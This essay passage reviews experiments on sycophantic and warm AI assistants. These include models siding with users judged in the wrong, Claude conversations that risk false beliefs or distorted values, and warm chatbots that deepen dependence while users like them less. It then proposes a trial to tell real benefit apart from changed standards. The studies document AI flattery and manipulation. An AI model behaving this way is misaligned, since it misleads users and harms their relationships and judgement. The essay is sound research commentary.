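In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models took the user's side. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had voted that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

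The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the one closest to ordinary use, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told the model to treat half the participants' behaviour as justified and the other half's as unjustified. Afterwards, on 7-point scales, those the model supported rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than the others did, and 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship, such as by apologising. Yet they also rated the AI's replies 0.46 points higher and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 0.61 points higher, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same work.

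Approval rose, but it is less clear whether the supported participants ended up worse off. The comparison model had to treat everybody's behaviour as unjustified, even though some of these people must have been in the right. The other two experiments avoid this problem by using stories in which Reddit readers had already judged the writer to be at fault. Participants imagined being the writer, and a supportive reply made them feel 1.6 to 2.1 points more in the right than a critical one, but they had no real relationship to repair. In all three experiments, Cheng and colleagues measured participants' intentions straight afterwards, not whether anyone later apologised.

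None of this shows that people's standards changed. A woman who decides she was right to leave her sister out of a party has changed her opinion of one quarrel, but she may still have the same view of what sisters owe each other and want the same things from advice.

Her approval may still fail Sumner's information condition. Participants described the AI as fair or objective about as often when it had been told to support them as when it had been told to criticise them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased but disagreeable ones as highly biased. Someone who values a reply as an outsider's honest opinion might value it much less if she knew the outsider had been told to agree with her.

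Rathje and colleagues also found that people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots because the chatbots validated them, but became more extreme and more certain because they heard only one side of the facts. If this is right, a developer could make an assistant present both sides without losing much of what users like about it.

### Conversations that users rate highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use, where nobody tells the assistant to take sides. They had a Claude model classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead a user to believe something false, adopt value judgements that were not her own, or act against her values. For example, Claude might tell a user that her partner was a narcissist, or write every message she sent him. Severe risks were rare, and the most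 common, that of false belief, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

To see how users felt about such conversations, the team classified more than 500,000 others that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The risky ones got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those with signs that the user had actually come to believe something false, but the share was well below average when there were signs that the user had acted or judged against their own values.

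That last result is partly due to the method, because the classifier identified such cases by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". Even so, the difference makes sense. A man who sends a message that Claude wrote and then hates how it sounds can withdraw his approval, but a man whom Claude has helped to convince that his neighbours are spying on him sees no reason to, and may be grateful for the warning. His standard may not have changed, since most people would want to be warned about spies, but he has the facts wrong.

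These data cannot show that the risky replies caused the good ratings. The same users might have given a more careful reply just as many thumbs-up, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. A risky reply may also do no harm, because someone who asks for help with a difficult message may send it and be glad for good reasons. Among the 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably become distorted, which would have been the closest evidence of a changed standard. But their method could have detected such a case only if the user had noticed the distortion and said so in the same conversation, so it would have missed someone like Nora, who would not have complained to her assistant that she no longer wanted friends.

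### Advice that people follow

Following advice is a more demanding form of approval than clicking a thumbs-up. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. The chatbot also gave tips about hobbies, and 59.5 per cent of the control group said they had followed them. People were about as ready to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones.

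The advice did not make people any happier than talking about hobbies did. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and satisfaction into one score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the control group, who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up the difference had shrunk to −0.02 (95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.04), so any benefit on this measure was very small at most.

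When researchers asked people whether the advice had made them feel better, those who had followed it answered about 1 point higher on a 5-point scale than those who had not. The gap was just as large in the control group, which had received tips about hobbies. Without that comparison, the advice would have looked successful. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion lifts people's spirits, or perhaps people who report following advice also tend to report feeling better.

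The trial does not show that the advice was useless. Every group talked to an AI, so we cannot compare the results with how people would have done with a friend's advice or with none. Good career advice may also take longer than three weeks to affect someone's wellbeing, or may never affect it measurably. Luettgau and colleagues did not test whether anyone's standard had changed, and one 20-minute conversation was unlikely to change it.

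Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that participants followed moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons. This was true whether the researchers attributed the advice to a chatbot or to a moral adviser. The researchers suspect that people facing a dilemma welcome advice as an easy way out. If so, we can't infer much about how good the reasons for a piece of advice were from whether someone followed it.

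### Liking it less and wanting it more

Nora is supposed to become more content with her assistant the longer she uses it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of a Llama model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to befriend the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

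At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful. Developers often train on ratings from a first conversation, which in this case exaggerated how much people would like a warm assistant later.

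Meanwhile, participants grew more attached to the AI. Each week they felt sadder about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. After four weeks, people who had used a warm version were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used a cold one. Kirk and colleagues classified 23 per cent of all participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

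The warm versions brought no lasting benefit. They lifted people's mood a little after each conversation, but this effect faded over the month. At the end, people who had used the warm versions did not differ detectably from those who had used the cold ones in depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection.

These results are closer to Parfit's drug case than to Comfort, since people came to want more of the AI's company without judging it to be better than before. The stronger desire may mean that their values had begun to change, or that they had tried something new and found they wanted more of it. One finding does not rely on self-report. Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end, and 44 per cent did. They were about twice as likely to do so as people in a separate study who had talked to it only once, although the researchers had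 not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

### When friends begin to seem worse

If an assistant raises what people expect from company, they should become less satisfied with the friends they already have. Comfort has this effect on Nora. She would rate a life with friends 7 by her original standard but only 5 by her new one.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations about personal matters with a version of GPT-4o that supported their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group used no AI. People who used the supportive version found it more helpful and felt more understood by it than people who used the neutral one. By the end, users of the supportive version were almost as inclined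 to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family.

They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and did not feel significantly less understood by them, so they were most likely judging similar social lives by a higher standard. The statistical analysis fits this explanation, since the drop in satisfaction was associated with how close the AI came to other people in making participants feel understood.

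Still, their friendships may have got worse. The supportive AI gave more self-centred advice than the other versions, and people who followed it may have become harder to get on with. Nobody asked their friends about this, and it would not show up in how much time they spent together.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people to test whether supportive AI turns people against those they discuss with it. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the supportive AI blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. This suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the critical model rather than the sycophantic one, although the two teams asked different questions.

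In another experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the supportive one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who had chosen another version to say that theirs gave the most useful advice. Even users themselves, then, distinguished between approving of a version and finding it useful, and a single rating out of 10 would have hidden that difference.

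In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) also looked for changes in what people expect from AI. On five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships. For some of them, the chatbot used personal information or remembered earlier conversations. All the groups came to rate the chatbot as more competent and useful, even though they did not find its replies any more appropriate. They also became more accepting of people seeking care and friendship from chatbots.

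This last change is one of the few direct measurements of a shift in values, but its cause is uncertain. Every group used a chatbot, so the change may partly come from answering the same questions twice. Participants may also have learned that chatbots were better at this than they had thought, which would be a good reason to change their minds. People in two of the three groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice. This didn't happen in the third group, whose chatbot had information from a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand, and the researchers can only guess why.

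### Help that people like and that works

Approval often accompanies real benefit. In a trial published in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by about half on average among the depressed participants who used it, a much larger improvement than among those on a waiting list. Users also reported a bond with Therabot about as strong as the one patients typically report with human therapists. Comparison with a waiting list cannot rule out that any attention would have helped, and participants reported their own symptoms. But depression questionnaires cover symptoms such as poor sleep and changes in appetite, and people's answers about these depend less on their personal standards than their answers about how well their lives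 are going.

AI can also persuade people of things they would rather not hear. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot argue with some 2,200 Americans about conspiracy theories they believed. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. This result is the opposite of what Sharma and colleagues saw in their worst cases, and it shows that an AI system can change people's minds by giving them better information.

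Even a sycophantic AI may sometimes improve a person's judgement. Human Progress quotes the abstract of an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings with advice from an AI. The AI flattered them and mostly gave arguments for the side they already favoured, but on average its advice moved them away from their initial leanings. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite. A plausible explanation is that people had already thought of the arguments for their own side, so the few for the other side were new to them.

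People other than the user can also approve of AI advice. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies in which experts ranked advice from AI models above the most popular advice on Reddit, both overall and for effectiveness. It also reports that GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The experts were not judging advice about their own lives, so nobody had flattered them or changed what they wanted. But they saw only the advice, so they could not know what would happen to the people who took it.

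### What would settle the matter

No study has measured all three things well, and the changed standard is the one that researchers have measured least.

| | Did people approve? | Did their standard change? | Were they better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | More when the AI took their side | Not measured | Less willing to apologise than after a critical AI |
| Sharma and colleagues | More when the conversation was risky | Not measured | Unknown, apart from some signs of false belief and regret |
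| Luettgau and colleagues | Three-quarters followed the advice | Not measured | No more than after talking about hobbies |
| Kirk and colleagues | Less over time with a warm AI | Perhaps, since they wanted more AI company | No more than with a cold AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | More when the AI was supportive | Probably, by a small amount | Less satisfied with other people |
| Akbulut and colleagues | More over time | Perhaps, but every group used a chatbot | Not shown |

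Most entries in the last column are also based on participants' self-reports. Self-reports are reasonable for measuring mood, but a trial that relies on life satisfaction could record a benefit even if participants had only changed the standard they judge their lives by.

Some tasks avoid this by having a right answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people try to discover a rule. Suppose the rule is "any even number" and a participant guesses "multiples of four". If the AI keeps giving her numbers that fit her guess, such as 8, 12 and 20, she will become more confident without getting any closer to the rule. The paper shows that even a perfectly rational reasoner would do the same if she took the examples at face value. Researchers can check whether a participant has found the rule without asking how she feels about the AI.

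There is no such answer to how Nora should live, so a trial for people like her would need several measures together. Researchers could recruit lonely people who had just moved to a new city and randomly assign each person no assistant, an ordinary commercial one, or one that kept encouraging them to meet people. It would be wrong to assign anyone to Comfort, but researchers could find out whether the ordinary assistant had some of Comfort's effects. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial that has part of this design. It included 486 students and compared those who had an app that encourages contact with other people with those who had no app.

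Before the trial began, participants would write down what they hoped their lives would be like in a year, so the researchers would not have to decide for them that friends were good. A man like Ira could write that he hoped for peace and quiet. Each participant would also name someone who knew them well, such as a sister, whom the researchers could ask about the participant's progress.

She would then rate her own life and two vignettes about fictional people, and later rate all three again. One vignette would describe a woman with hardly any friends who talks to an AI assistant every evening, and the other a man with plenty of friends and a long commute. In this invented example, the participant's rating of her own life rises from 4 to 7, and her other answers help to explain why.

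| | Her life improved | Her standard changed | She uses the scale differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own life | 4 to 7 | 4 to 7 | 4 to 7 |
| The woman with the assistant | 2 to 2 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 |
| The man with the commute | 6 to 6 | 6 to 6 | 6 to 8 |
| Friends she sees in a month, according to her sister | 1 to 5 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

One vignette could reveal a shift in the scale, as in Elena's case, but could not distinguish it from a new view of life without friends. With two vignettes, a shift in the scale should raise both ratings, while a new view should raise only the woman's. Real answers would be harder to interpret, because an assistant could have more than one of these effects and people remember their earlier answers. Comparing whole groups would reduce the effect of memory, since everyone would answer the same questions the same number of times.

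The trial would need about 530 participants in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found in satisfaction with other people. It would also have to last longer than most of the existing trials, because a new friendship can take six months to form, and Kirk and colleagues found that ratings can change considerably even in one month. It should test a current assistant, because GPT-4o and the Llama model in these trials both date from 2024.

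If such a trial found that many people's standards had changed while their sisters saw no improvement, those people might still have learned something true about themselves, as someone does who tries managing people and hates it. To find out, researchers could take the assistant away from a random half of its users a month or two before the final questions. If these people went back to wanting friends while the others did not, the change had depended on the assistant's continued influence. If they kept their new view, they might have learned that solitude suited them, or the assistant might have persuaded them so thoroughly that the effect lasted without it.
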